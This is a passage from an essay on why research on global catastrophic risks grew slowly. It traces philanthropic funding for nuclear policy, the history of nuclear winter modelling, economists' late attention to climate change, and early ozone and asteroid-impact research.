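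Concern about the arms race was widespread among physicists in those years. By 1987 more than half of the physicists in the top 20 American physics departments had pledged not to work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against missiles. But the pledge didn't create any posts for studying the arms race.

After the Cold War, Ford turned to social justice and education at home, and MacArthur broadened its programme to include migration and sustainability. The usual explanation is that funders thought the danger had passed. According to an article in The Nation, some funders, including the Alton Jones Foundation, also ceased to exist, and nobody took their place. Either way, the field came to depend on fewer foundations.

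MacArthur tried to get universities to take over some of the cost. In 2002 it offered to fund faculty posts for scientists who would work on security policy, if the universities kept funding the posts afterwards. Many recipients used the money for existing positions, although Cornell created a new one. Funding a post may therefore not increase the number of people in the field.

In 2015 MacArthur changed its approach and made nuclear risk one of its "Big Bets", large programmes with a time limit, giving the field roughly $100 million between 2015 and 2020. In 2021 it announced that it would leave after a last round of about $30 million. The MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* explains that Big Bets were always temporary and that a review had concluded this one would not reach its goals in time. But the foundation also closed the programme earlier than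 planned. Its evaluators had found no clear path from the grants to the intended results, though they were judging the Big Bet's strategy and not the whole nuclear field.

Estimates of how much the field stood to lose vary. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, put private funding for nuclear issues at about $47 million a year, of which MacArthur gave about $15 million, or 32%. MacArthur estimated its own share at about 45% of the philanthropic money that went to civil society groups. The forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* quotes annual totals of $83.7 million for 2018, $49.8 million for 2019 and $27.2 million for 2021. If these are right, funding began to fall well before MacArthur's last grants, though late reporting may have made the 2021 figure too low.

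Toma expected a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain", but estimated the immediate funding gap at only about $5 million a year because Longview Philanthropy, a newer grant-maker, planned to give around $10 million. Much of that money never arrived because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Longview had only about $500,000 for nuclear weapons policy in 2023. Replacing the planned $10 million with that figure raises Toma's estimate of the gap to $14.5 million.

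The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) is the best evidence of what happened next. It draws on interviews with 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024. Ten organisations that MacArthur considered essential to the field had received $12.8 million to help them adjust, and nearly half of them had found some replacement money. Most still worried about whether they could carry on as before. A few grantees said that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of scarce funding and poor working conditions. The same people had led the field for decades and newcomers found it hard to get established, which was the problem Doty and Bundy had set out to solve fifty years earlier.

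These interviews don't show how many posts disappeared, and some of the last grants were still running when the interviews ended. Harvard's Managing the Atom project, which had received about $20 million from MacArthur since 1987, was among the groups funded in the final round. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, founded in 1974, received $1 million over four years. Stanford's centre received a $1 million endowment that will support one nuclear policy fellow every two years in perpetuity, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Stanford University, Center for International Security and Cooperation*. If the endowment pays out 4% a year, it yields $40,000, so each fellowship needs two years of income. Permanent posts are expensive, and a departing foundation can afford to endow only a few.

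The older centres have so far outlasted several changes of funder. By Snodin and Kinniment's test, however, it is doubtful that American research on nuclear risk was self-sustaining in 2021, because one foundation's departure could do so much damage. The field's scholars have their own journals and vocabulary, which may be why Jehn and colleagues found no separate nuclear cluster in the literature on global catastrophic risk.

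### The rise of nuclear winter

In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks published the first paper on smoke from a nuclear war. They pointed out that such a war could start vast forest fires and fill the lower atmosphere with dark smoke, but they didn't say whether the ground would become colder or warmer. In 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan argued in a paper known as TTAPS, after their initials, that burning cities and industrial sites would produce even more smoke than forests, and they named the result "nuclear winter" (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023, *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*).

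The mechanism has four steps:

1. Nuclear explosions set fire to cities, and the fires produce soot.
2. The heat of the fires carries some of the soot upwards. Sunlight then warms the soot and the air around it, so the soot rises further, into the stratosphere.
3. The stratosphere lies above the rain that would wash the soot out, so the soot stays there for years and spreads around the world.
4. The soot absorbs sunlight that would otherwise reach the ground, and the surface becomes cold, dark and dry. Harvests may then fail in countries that took no part in the war.

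The TTAPS team modelled a single column of air above land that stored no heat. The model showed how temperature changed with height but left out winds and the warmth of the oceans. In the same year, the Soviet scientists Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov ran a three-dimensional model that included an ocean. Their model was crude, with only two layers of atmosphere and grid cells of 12 by 15 degrees. With 150 million tonnes of smoke, it still produced temperatures far below freezing over land. American groups obtained similar results with other models over the next two years.

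Governments and scientific bodies responded quickly, and US and international agencies paid for a series of large studies. The US National Academy of Sciences reported in 1985, and SCOPE, an international scientific committee on environmental problems, published its assessment in 1986. The United Nations produced its own study in 1988. The lag from first paper to international assessment was about four years, compared with 28 years from Hiroshima to Ford's university centres. Part of the reason is that atmospheric scientists already had salaries, computers and climate models, and could study nuclear winter by adding smoke to the models. They did this without needing or getting a new department.

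Scientists began to dispute how severe the cooling would be almost at once. Sagan argued that even a successful first strike could ruin the country that launched it, because smoke from the enemy's cities would spread around the world. Edward Teller, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, called him a "propagandizer". Teller didn't deny that the climate might cool, but he said the uncertainties were too great for anyone to know. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) thinks that scientists at universities and civilian laboratories have tended to predict severe cooling ever since, while those at nuclear weapons laboratories have tended to doubt it.

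This division is real, but employers don't explain every disagreement. The large studies of the 1980s softened the most extreme predictions of freezing. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, who both worked at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, a civilian laboratory, argued that the cooling would probably be much milder than the first papers had suggested. In 1990 the TTAPS team reviewed the evidence and maintained that a nuclear winter was possible. After about 1990 climate modellers largely dropped the subject, and Robock and colleagues know of no new modelling on it for the next decade and a half.

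### The revival from 2007

Several of the scientists who resumed the research had worked on it in the 1980s. Toon and Turco led a study estimating the smoke from a war between India and Pakistan in which 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs hit cities. Alan Robock, who had published on nuclear winter in 1984, put the resulting 5 million tonnes of soot into a modern climate model. Earlier models had mostly covered weeks or months, and often left out the upper atmosphere. The new one included a full ocean and 23 layers of atmosphere up to 80 kilometres, and computers were now fast enough to simulate ten years with it.

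The average temperature of the world fell by more than 1°C. The soot also lasted longer than earlier modellers had been able to show. Its quantity declined roughly as

*M*(*t*) = *M*<sub>0</sub> *e*<sup>−*t*/7</sup>,

where *M*<sub>0</sub> is the amount at the start and *t* is the time in years. About half of the soot would remain after five years and a quarter after ten. A regional war wouldn't cause a nuclear winter in the original sense, but it could damage harvests around the world for years. The team also repeated the 150-million-tonne case and again found freezing summers over much of the Northern Hemisphere.

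These results depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, which is still the main point of dispute. If rain removes most of it on the way up, or if modern cities burn less fiercely than the team assumed, the cooling could be far smaller. A better climate model can't settle this, because the amount of soot is an input to the model.

Philanthropists later funded the work. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave $2.98 million in 2017 and another $3 million in 2020 for the research led by Robock and Toon. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, awarded about $3.6 million for nuclear war research in 2022, including $1 million for the same group. That group received 73% of the roughly $9.5 million in these grants. The review *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* gives philanthropy much of the credit for the revival. These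 grants probably helped the research grow, but they can't have started the revival, since they began ten years after the 2007 papers. The research could easily lapse again because so much of the money goes to one team and comes from so few donors.

Official bodies returned to the subject in the 2020s. Congress requested a new study in its defence legislation for 2021, which led to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee set out four scenarios for others to use, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, but did no modelling of its own. It followed the chain of causes from the explosions to the effects on society and found large uncertainties at every link. Scientists know little about how much material in a modern city would burn, how high the smoke would rise or how quickly rain would remove it. These uncertainties accumulate along the chain,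 so estimates of famine are less certain than estimates of cooling. A scientific panel set up by the United Nations is due to report in 2027.

### Why did the research stop?

The historian Simone Turchetti gives a political explanation. In *The Frosty Diplomacy of Nuclear Winter* (2022), he describes how Crutzen tried to bring nuclear winter research into NATO's science programme. Robert Chabbal, a physicist who worked for NATO, secretly blocked the plan because he feared it would discredit nuclear deterrence. NATO officials instead supported research that made the environmental effects of nuclear war look less serious. At a seminar in Erice, Sicily, Teller and the physicist Antonino Zichichi cast doubt on the theory, and the US Department of Defense endorsed the seminar's conclusions.

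This is good evidence that some officials wanted the research to stop. It is weaker evidence that they caused the lapse, because NATO was only one possible funder and US agencies were paying for large studies at about the same time. Political opposition may have mattered more once the first studies were finished and the agencies had to decide whether to fund more.

The timing of the lapse only partly fits the end of the Cold War. The last papers of the first wave were appearing when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, and foundations were leaving the wider nuclear field in the same period, but funders had begun to cut nuclear winter research in the late 1980s. The revival in 2007 also came too early to be simply a response to danger between the great powers, since Ross dates the return of serious nuclear tension to 2017. The researchers in 2007 were thinking about India and Pakistan, and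 they had much better computers.

Scientific doubt could have either discouraged or encouraged research. If funders came to believe that the cooling would be mild, they had less reason to pay for further study. But uncertainty about a possible global famine is also a reason to do more research, and the TTAPS team listed important open questions in 1990. Robock and colleagues remember the basic science as seeming settled by then. Modellers who thought the main question had been answered, and whose computers couldn't handle the details, had little to gain from repeating the experiment. This resembles the wait for tools that Snodin and Kinniment found in several technology fields, except that the nuclear winter researchers had published their main result before the wait began.

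None of this explains why research on nuclear winter stopped almost completely while research on arms control continued. Both lost money and attention at the end of the Cold War, and both had powerful opponents. Arms control probably survived mainly because it had centres, endowments, fellowships and a journal, and its staff had to find something to work on. In the 1990s, for example, Harvard's centre could turn to the security of nuclear weapons in the former Soviet republics. Nuclear winter had no centre. Its researchers worked in atmospheric science departments, where they could switch to volcanoes or global warming without losing their jobs. This also made the revival easier, because the people and skills were still there in 2007.

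The comparison involves only two fields, and arms control also had more practical work to do after 1991. But nuclear winter research had neither a research centre nor a regular user for its results. Malhotra and Jaworek (2023), in *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict*, conclude that the wider consequences of nuclear war have been "only incidental" to nuclear policy for forty years. Robock and his colleagues believe that the prediction of nuclear winter helped to end the arms race, and they quote Mikhail Gorbachev's statement that it was a great stimulus to act. Both views can be true, because a prediction can move a leader while his officials carry on planning as before. The Department of Defense continued to assess mainly the immediate effects of nuclear weapons, such as blast and local fallout, so it had no routine need for climate models.

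The 2025 committee's recommendations could finally give the subject an institutional home, though a contentious one. The National Academies want the National Nuclear Security Administration to convene experts on war scenarios and coordinate work on better maps of what would burn in cities. That agency runs the weapons laboratories, whose scientists have been the theory's main critics. The agency has far more money and computing power than the universities, as well as access to classified weapons information. But Ross reports that its scientists don't collaborate with the university researchers, who learn about the laboratories' work from conferences and publications. If the agency pays for most of the research, the subject may become more secure, but the researchers who revived it may have less say in what gets studied.

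## Why did climate change take so long to reach some disciplines?

Geophysicists were tracking carbon dioxide in the air by 1958, and by 1977 research on climate change had its own journal. Economists also began publishing on it in the 1970s, but the subject didn't take up more than 2% of their leading journals until 2018. Scientists were delayed at first mostly because they had to wait for instruments, data and computers, while the later delay in economics seems to come from the way academics choose their topics. Campaigns by fossil-fuel companies probably held back climate policy much more than climate research.

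### From Arrhenius to the IPCC

In an 1896 paper, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6°C. *Dispersion and Disparity* dates scientific research on climate change from this paper. That makes an awkward starting point for measuring the delay, because Arrhenius was trying to explain the ice ages and thought that warming from coal would come slowly and be welcome. Guy Callendar, an English steam engineer who argued in 1938 that the warming had already begun, also expected it to do more good than harm.

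Scientists who doubted in 1900 that carbon dioxide emissions would warm the climate had decent reasons. Many believed that water vapour already absorbed most of the infrared radiation that carbon dioxide could absorb, so adding more of the gas would change little. They also assumed that the oceans would absorb nearly all the carbon dioxide released by chimneys. Nobody had the instruments to check either belief at the time.

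No profession was ready to take up the problem, either. *Rise of interdisciplinary research on climate* (2012) describes climatology before the mid-twentieth century as a stagnant field that collected regional statistics and had little to do with physics. Climatologists thought of climate as a fixed average, so climate change seemed "a contradiction in terms" to many of them, according to *Climatology as a Profession* (2004). The few people who studied it barely knew of one another. *Modelling and the Nation* recounts that the climate section of Britain's Meteorological Office kept the records of about 5,000 amateur weather observers.

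The Second World War and the Cold War brought money into meteorology and oceanography because armed forces needed to understand the air and the sea. The military also funded better calculations of how infrared radiation passes through the atmosphere, because it wanted to detect heat. In the 1950s, these calculations showed that extra carbon dioxide would trap heat after all.

In 1957 Roger Revelle and Hans Suess, of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, tackled the question of the oceans. Coal and oil are so old that their radioactive carbon has decayed, so Revelle and Suess could use radioactive carbon to estimate how fast seawater takes up carbon dioxide. Revelle also realised that the chemistry of seawater resists the extra gas. Roughly,

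Δ*S*/*S* = (1/10) × Δ*A*/*A*,

where *A* is the amount of carbon dioxide in the air and *S* is the carbon dissolved in surface water. If the amount in the air rises by 10%, surface water holds only about 1% more carbon once the two are in balance. The oceans would therefore remove emissions more slowly than people had assumed.

Charles David Keeling, of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, began measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958, using an infrared gas analyser. His first funding came through the International Geophysical Year, a programme in which dozens of countries on both sides of the Cold War studied the Earth together. Within a few years he had shown that the carbon dioxide level was rising. Budget cuts interrupted his now-famous record for a few months in 1964.

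In 1965 the US president's science advisers published a report on pollution. A group under Revelle wrote its section on carbon dioxide, which described possible harms, including a melting Antarctic ice cap and higher seas. The report is probably the first document in the sequence that is clearly a technical warning.

Scientists needed computers to estimate the size of the warming. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, at a US government laboratory, modelled a column of air and found that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the surface by about 2.3°C. Stephen Schneider founded the journal *Climatic Change* in 1977. In 1979 the White House science office wanted to know whether it could trust the models, and a National Academy of Sciences panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated a warming of about 3°C, plus or minus 1.5°C. *Climate services for society* describes how experts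 at the first World Climate Conference that year called on governments to predict and prevent harmful human changes to the climate.

| Marker of uptake | Event | Years after 1896 | Years after 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First published technical warning | Arrhenius (1896), or the US advisers' report (1965) | 0 | 0 |
| First dedicated grant or programme | Funding for Keeling's measurements (1958) | 62 | 7 years earlier |
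| First lasting institution | *Climatic Change* (1977) | 81 | 12 |
| Regular teaching and posts | New university centres (roughly the 1990s) | About 100 | About 30 |
| Self-sustaining field | Many national research programmes (about 1990) | About 94 | About 25 |

The last two dates are rough judgements, since courses and jobs leave fewer records than journals. The choice of starting date matters more. Uptake of climate change looks very slow if measured from Arrhenius but fairly ordinary if measured from 1965. A lag of about 25 years before the field became self-sustaining is not far from the median of 18 that Snodin and Kinniment found for new technologies, although they counted from the first deliberate work. Ozone research developed much faster, but it started later and could use much of the same equipment.

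Two United Nations bodies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. It gave climate research a regular user for its results, which nuclear winter research had lacked. The IPCC has produced a new assessment every five to eight years, and national programmes grew around it. In 1990 the Meteorological Office opened the Hadley Centre for climate prediction, and Congress put the American research programme into law.

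According to *Climate Change Research in View of Bibliometrics*, the number of climate papers published each year rose tenfold between 1991 and 2010. The total number of papers in the same database roughly doubled, so climate change's share of papers grew about fivefold. The count also jumps between 1990 and 1991, but the database has no abstracts from before 1991, so searches miss most of the earlier papers. The jump could therefore be mistaken for an effect of the IPCC's first report.

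### How many economists work on climate change?

A few economists took up climate change soon after the modellers did, but hardly any others followed. *Economics research and climate change* (Gaeta, Ghinoi and colleagues, 2021) found that the earliest paper on the subject in a leading economics journal dates from 1974. William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on climate economics, published a paper on climate change in the *American Economic Review* in 1977. He had already noted that warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take the climate outside its range of the past several hundred thousand years. Economics Observatory's *How have economists thought about climate change?* (2022) traces the later 2°C target to this remark.

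In *Why are economists letting down the world on climate change?* (2019), the economists Andrew Oswald and Nicholas Stern counted the articles on climate change in nine leading general economics journals. They searched for the words "climate", "carbon" or "warming", then removed irrelevant results by hand, such as articles on the climate of industrial relations. They also excluded book reviews, comments, special issues and one journal's conference papers. That left 57 articles out of about 77,000, or 0.07%. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the most cited of the nine, had none. Gaeta and colleagues found that it had published a paper on climatic change in 1917, but that paper was about the Roman Empire.

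Oswald and Stern's count of 57 climate change articles out of 77,000 in nine journals makes economists look worse than they were. In *Economics Research in the Twenty-First Century*, Gomes counted 11,356 articles in seven top journals between 2000 and 2024, or about 65 a year for each journal. At that rate, nine journals would need roughly 130 years to publish 77,000 articles. The total must therefore include either many decades in which nobody could have written about global warming or many items that Oswald and Stern excluded from the 57. If all 57 had appeared since 2000, they would make up about 0.5% of the articles from those years, which is seven times the original percentage but still very low.

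Other counts give quite different impressions, depending on which journals they cover.

| Count | Journals | Period | Papers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodall | 30 leading economics journals | 1970–2006 | 63 |
| Oswald and Stern | 9 general journals | To August 2019 | 57 |
| Economics Observatory | The same 9 | To September 2021 | 141 |
| Economics Observatory | 3 environmental journals | To September 2021 | 1,595 |
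| Gaeta and colleagues | 190 leading titles | 1974 to March 2021 | 3,364 |
| Gomes | 7 top journals | 2000–2024 | 271 (all environmental topics) |

Most of the research was in specialist journals, which Oswald and Stern didn't search. The Economics Observatory's search found 1,197 papers in *Ecological Economics* alone. Gaeta and colleagues found only 559 in the same journal, but they used a different database and searched for "climate change" and close variants instead of single words. Their results still support the main complaint, since 54 of the 190 journals had published nothing on climate change. *Economics Journals' engagement in the planetary emergency* covers the top 300 economics journals between 2000 and 2019. In 71% of them, less than 1% of the articles were about climate change.

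The rise from 57 to 141 articles is weak evidence of a surge after Oswald and Stern's complaint, because the later search included conference papers and the *American Economic Review* alone accounts for 46 of the 84 extra articles. The total for the other eight journals doubled from 38 to 76 in two years, which is implausibly fast and probably means the second search had a looser filter.

General economics journals have started to catch up on climate change, about thirty years after the IPCC's first report. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* seems to have published its first article on modern climate change in 2021, and has since published a 69-page study of deaths from warming (listed in IDEAS/RePEc, an index of economics papers). At the American Economic Association's 2020 meeting, only two of about 180 sessions had "climate change" or "carbon" in the title. Four years later, a New York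 Times journalist found several climate presentations in nearly every time slot and people standing at the back of the room (article reposted by Heins in *We're All Climate Economists Now*).

### Why did economists stay away?

Oswald and Stern suspect that economists don't write about climate change because other economists don't. They call this a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing course alone. A simple model shows how it could happen. Let *x* be the share of economists who work on climate change. Someone who joins them gains

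*b* + *ax*,

where *b* is the value of the work in itself and *ax* is the value of having colleagues who can referee it, cite it and offer jobs. Learning the subject costs *c*. If *c* is larger than *b* but smaller than *a* + *b*, nobody enters when *x* is 0 and everybody stays when *x* is 1. The tipping point is *x* = (*c* − *b*)/*a*. With *b* = 2, *a* = 10 and *c* = 5, this is 0.3, so the subject would shrink whenever fewer than 30% of economists worked on it.

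Real economists differ and can choose different subjects, but the model explains why concern about the climate may make little difference. It also explains why Oswald and Stern appealed to editors and senior professors. If Oswald and Stern are right, a temporary push could have permanent effects.

For *Why Do Relatively Few Economists Work on Climate Change?*, Pestel and Oswald (2021) invited 1,754 members of a network of labour economists to answer a short survey, and 281 did. Over 90% of respondents were concerned or very concerned about climate change, but 72% had never done research on it. The invitation mentioned the topic, so people who had worked on it were probably more likely to reply, and the true share across the network who had never researched it may be higher than 72%.

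About 80% of those who had done no climate research said they lacked the time or resources. Pestel and Oswald find this puzzling, because most respondents had senior posts and could study what they liked. Only 12% blamed poor chances of publication, and 7% blamed discouragement by their employer. This is evidence against the simplest version of the Nash explanation, in which economists avoid the subject because they expect journals to reject their papers.

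But "time or resources" could well include the time needed to learn the subject. More than half of the non-researchers also ticked "other", and some comments mentioned a lack of expertise and the initial effort of entering a new field. A labour economist who spends a year learning about climate data gives up a year of papers on wages. Pestel and Oswald themselves call the Nash explanation a conjecture.

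Career incentives probably explain part of the delay. Many business schools use a *Financial Times* list of 50 journals when they decide on promotions. Gaeta and colleagues found that none of the ten journals with the most climate papers was on the list. A young economist could publish on climate change without much trouble, but perhaps not in a journal that would help her get a permanent post. This explanation fits the survey answers better than the idea that journals in general reject such papers.

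### Do climate researchers neglect the worst cases?

A discipline can accept a risk and still do little research on its worst outcomes. In *Betting on the best case*, Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021) used text mining to count how often IPCC reports mentioned each level of warming, then compared the counts with how likely each level was. The reports mentioned 1.5 and 2°C far too often for their likelihood. They mentioned warming of 3°C or more much less, although the researchers estimated that it was likelier. *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures*, a follow-up study by Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, dates the shift to the fifth assessment report, which the IPCC completed in 2014. In the sixth report, only 14% of the temperature mentions were above 2°C.

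A critic in an online discussion of *Betting on the best case* objected that the count relies on the wrong search terms. Researchers who study the effects of climate change often name a scenario instead of a temperature. They compare a low-emissions scenario with one called RCP8.5, in which emissions keep rising and the world warms by more than 4°C by the end of the century. A search for "4°C" could miss a study of crops under RCP8.5, even though that study is about high warming. The critic also said that Jehn's team had used too wide a range for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. The team conceded that newer estimates were narrower but replied that the average had hardly changed.

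The objection about RCP8.5 is a good one, so the figures can't be read as the share of all research that covers high warming. They are better evidence of what governments want to read about. Governments had agreed on a 2°C limit by 2010 and added 1.5°C as an aspiration in 2015, so the IPCC had good reason to compare those two levels. Moderately high warming of around 3°C could still get less attention than its likelihood deserves, because RCP8.5 covers the extreme and policy targets cover the low end.

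Research on a much hotter world can also stop short of studying catastrophe, as when a paper estimates maize yields at 4°C but not what would follow from them. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) asked whether climate change could lead to worldwide societal collapse or even human extinction. It argued that researchers know too little about this because they rarely follow the damage from one system to the next, for example from failed harvests to migration and war. It proposed a research programme on mass deaths, on how countries might pass crises to one another, and on warming combined with other disasters. Some of the people interested in this work are in existential risk studies rather than climate science.

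Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal that scientists should neither understate nor overstate catastrophic risks. They argued that researchers already rely too heavily on emissions scenarios that have become implausible. Kemp and colleagues answered that the risks were plausible and still neglected. The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Many papers that use RCP8.5 may exaggerate future warming without examining whether it would cause societies to collapse. But the critics are right that a study of collapse is more useful if it starts from a plausible level of warming.

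### Are climate scientists too cautious?

One explanation for the neglect is that scientists dislike sounding dramatic. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, call this "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists are expected to be restrained, sceptical and dispassionate, so they demand more evidence for an alarming result than for a mild one. If they do this consistently, their predictions will tend to be too low. The paper's cases include the loss of Arctic ozone and the possible break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet.

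The climate-science blog RealClimate (2019) doubts this and attributes the same examples to a preference for things that scientists can quantify. The IPCC's main sea-level projections in 2007, for example, left out any future acceleration of the ice sheets because the models of the time couldn't calculate it. The projections were too low as a result, but the same preference could equally have excluded a reassuring process that the models couldn't calculate. To separate the two explanations, one would need to check whether a large number of such omissions tend to understate the danger. A handful of cases chosen because the danger turned out to be larger than projected can't show this.

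Some evidence points in the other direction. The Spectator Australia quotes a 2026 study by Galiani and colleagues, who used language models to compare the IPCC's technical summaries with its summaries for policymakers and with newspaper reports. They found that each stage moved towards the more severe end of the evidence but stayed within the accepted ranges. This doesn't refute Brysse and colleagues, who wrote about the predictions themselves. Scientists could make predictions that are too cautious and then stress the larger numbers when they write for ministers.

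Caution can't explain why economists were late, because scientists can only understate a risk they are already studying. It may help explain why those who did study the climate did not study the worst cases. Cautious language could even have helped the subject spread, because a young field needs the respect of other fields. Oreskes and Lewandowsky (2015), in *Reticence, Accuracy and Efficacy*, describe the fear that scientists who "cry wolf" will lose their credibility.

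Uncertainty also explains less of the later delays than it first appears to. It was a serious obstacle until the late 1950s, because nobody knew whether carbon dioxide was building up in the atmosphere. But in 1979 Charney's panel estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and the IPCC still gave the same range in 2013. Research grew enormously over those decades even though this central uncertainty barely shrank. Scientists can apply for grants to study an open question, though a government may treat it as a reason to wait.

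### What delayed policy?

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway described how a small number of scientists and industry-funded groups cast doubt on the science of global warming, as some of them had on the dangers of tobacco. In 1989, for instance, oil, coal and car companies helped found the Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied against limits on emissions until 2002. Asterisk's *Merchants of Certainty* disputes that such campaigns were the main obstacle to climate policy. It also argues that uncertainty about the danger is a good reason to cut emissions, and that environmentalists now wrongly treat talk of uncertainty as a form of denial.

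The campaigns didn't stop climate research, since the number of climate papers rose tenfold over a period that includes the campaigns' busiest years. They also don't explain why economics was slow to take up the subject, because economists were overwhelmingly worried about climate change when Pestel and Oswald surveyed them. But the campaigns may have led climate researchers to choose milder words. Brysse and colleagues point out that sceptics had spent two decades accusing the field of alarmism. Some researchers also lost time to hostile investigations.

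Policy also faced obstacles that more research would not have removed. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost, while the benefits are spread across the world and go mostly to people who aren't yet born. Each government therefore has a reason to let others act first. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no limits for developing countries. By then the IPCC had concluded that human activities were affecting the climate.

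It is less clear how much the shortage of economists contributed to government inaction. In the New York Times in October 2019, Oreskes and Stern blamed failures of economic analysis for some of the inaction. The Harvard economist Robert Stavins replied that this greatly overstated economists' influence. He is probably right that governments would have moved slowly anyway. But Nordhaus's early models recommended only modest cuts in emissions, and for years few economists outside a small specialist group were in a position to challenge the models' assumptions. If the field had been larger, economists might have debated those assumptions in the 1990s, when the advice to go slowly suited politicians.

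## Why were ozone loss, asteroid impacts and chemical mutagens taken up sooner?

Only ozone loss was clearly taken up quickly. Chemists published their warning in 1974, and a year later Congress told NASA to start a research programme on the upper atmosphere. Astronomers waited 18 years, from 1980 to 1998, for a NASA programme to find dangerous asteroids. Geneticists took 14 years, from 1955 to 1969, to organise research on chemical mutagens, which are chemicals that change genes. All three groups already had a discipline with suitable tools, unlike the first people to worry about carbon dioxide. The groups differed in how easily other scientists could check their claims, and in whether a government agency had its own reasons to pay for the work.

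### Ozone loss

Ozone, a form of oxygen, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light in the stratosphere. In 1973 Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, wanted to know what happened to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, once they escaped into the air. He didn't need a new funder. Rowland (1987) recalls that the US Atomic Energy Commission had funded his work on radioactive isotopes since 1956, and that he proposed to widen that work to include CFCs. Mario Molina joined him that year as a postdoctoral researcher.

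They worked out that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs, so the gases last for 50 to 150 years and drift up into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms, which start a chain reaction:

Cl + O<sub>3</sub> → ClO + O<sub>2</sub>

ClO + O → Cl + O<sub>2</sub>

The first step destroys an ozone molecule. The second frees the chlorine atom to attack another, so a single atom can destroy thousands.

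Other scientists could test the CFC hypothesis quickly because they could measure each step. Chemists could time the reactions in a laboratory, and instruments on balloons could show whether CFCs thinned out at the expected height. James Anderson and his collaborators also found chlorine monoxide (ClO) in the stratosphere. History of Information calls this measurement especially convincing because chlorine monoxide forms when chlorine reacts with ozone. In 1976 the National Academy of Sciences concluded that the evidence strongly supported the hypothesis.

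The research on ozone loss needed publicity to attract attention. Rowland says that his and Molina's first paper, published in *Nature* in June 1974, passed almost unnoticed. That summer they wrote an unsolicited 150-page report for the Atomic Energy Commission, and in September they took five copies to a meeting of the American Chemical Society. The society held a press conference, newspapers across the country covered it, and within weeks the two chemists had to hand out about 250 more copies. Science News' *Freon* reported Rowland's forecast that CFCs would destroy 10% of the ozone layer within 50 years if production kept growing by 9% a year. The Academy convened an urgent five-member panel that included Rowland in late October, and Congress held hearings in December.

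The timing was lucky because the US government was already paying for models and measurements of the stratosphere. Scientists had been arguing since 1971 about whether exhaust from supersonic airliners would damage the ozone layer. NASA also had a stake in whether chlorine would damage it, because the rockets of its planned space shuttle would release chlorine. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had worked out the same chlorine reaction in 1973 while studying shuttle exhaust. When Congress gave NASA the job of researching the upper atmosphere in 1975, the agency had the satellites and aircraft to do it, and it had room for new work because the Moon landings were over.

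CFC manufacturers fought the theory. The Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Warning* describes industry officials who followed Rowland to his talks and asked hostile questions. Organizers of some professional meetings invited him to speak and then quietly withdrew the invitation. But in 1975 DuPont, the largest manufacturer, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. That promise gave everyone a reason to fund more research.

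The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and public interest then faded. Scientists agreed on the mechanism, but their estimates of the damage kept changing, and by 1984 had fallen to a few per cent of the ozone layer. In 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station was collapsing every spring. Losses reached 50% in October, over an area of about six million square miles. This was the worst consequence of the original theory, and the quick tests that confirmed the theory in the 1970s had not revealed it. No model had predicted anything like it either, because the modellers had left out reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds, which turn harmless chlorine compounds into destructive ones.

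Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits CFCs, in September 1987, while scientists were still investigating the cause of the ozone hole. The following March, NASA reported that CFCs were destroying ozone far faster than anyone had thought, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making them. The treaty also requires governments to have experts reassess the evidence at least every four years. Expert panels cover the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and economics of replacing the chemicals. These panels gave ozone researchers a regular use for their results a year before the IPCC did the same for climate scientists.

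### Asteroid impacts

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter, and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel reported unusually large amounts of iridium in a thin layer of clay that formed when the dinosaurs died out. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in meteorites. They concluded that an asteroid about 10 kilometres wide had struck the Earth and thrown up enough dust to block the sunlight that plants needed.

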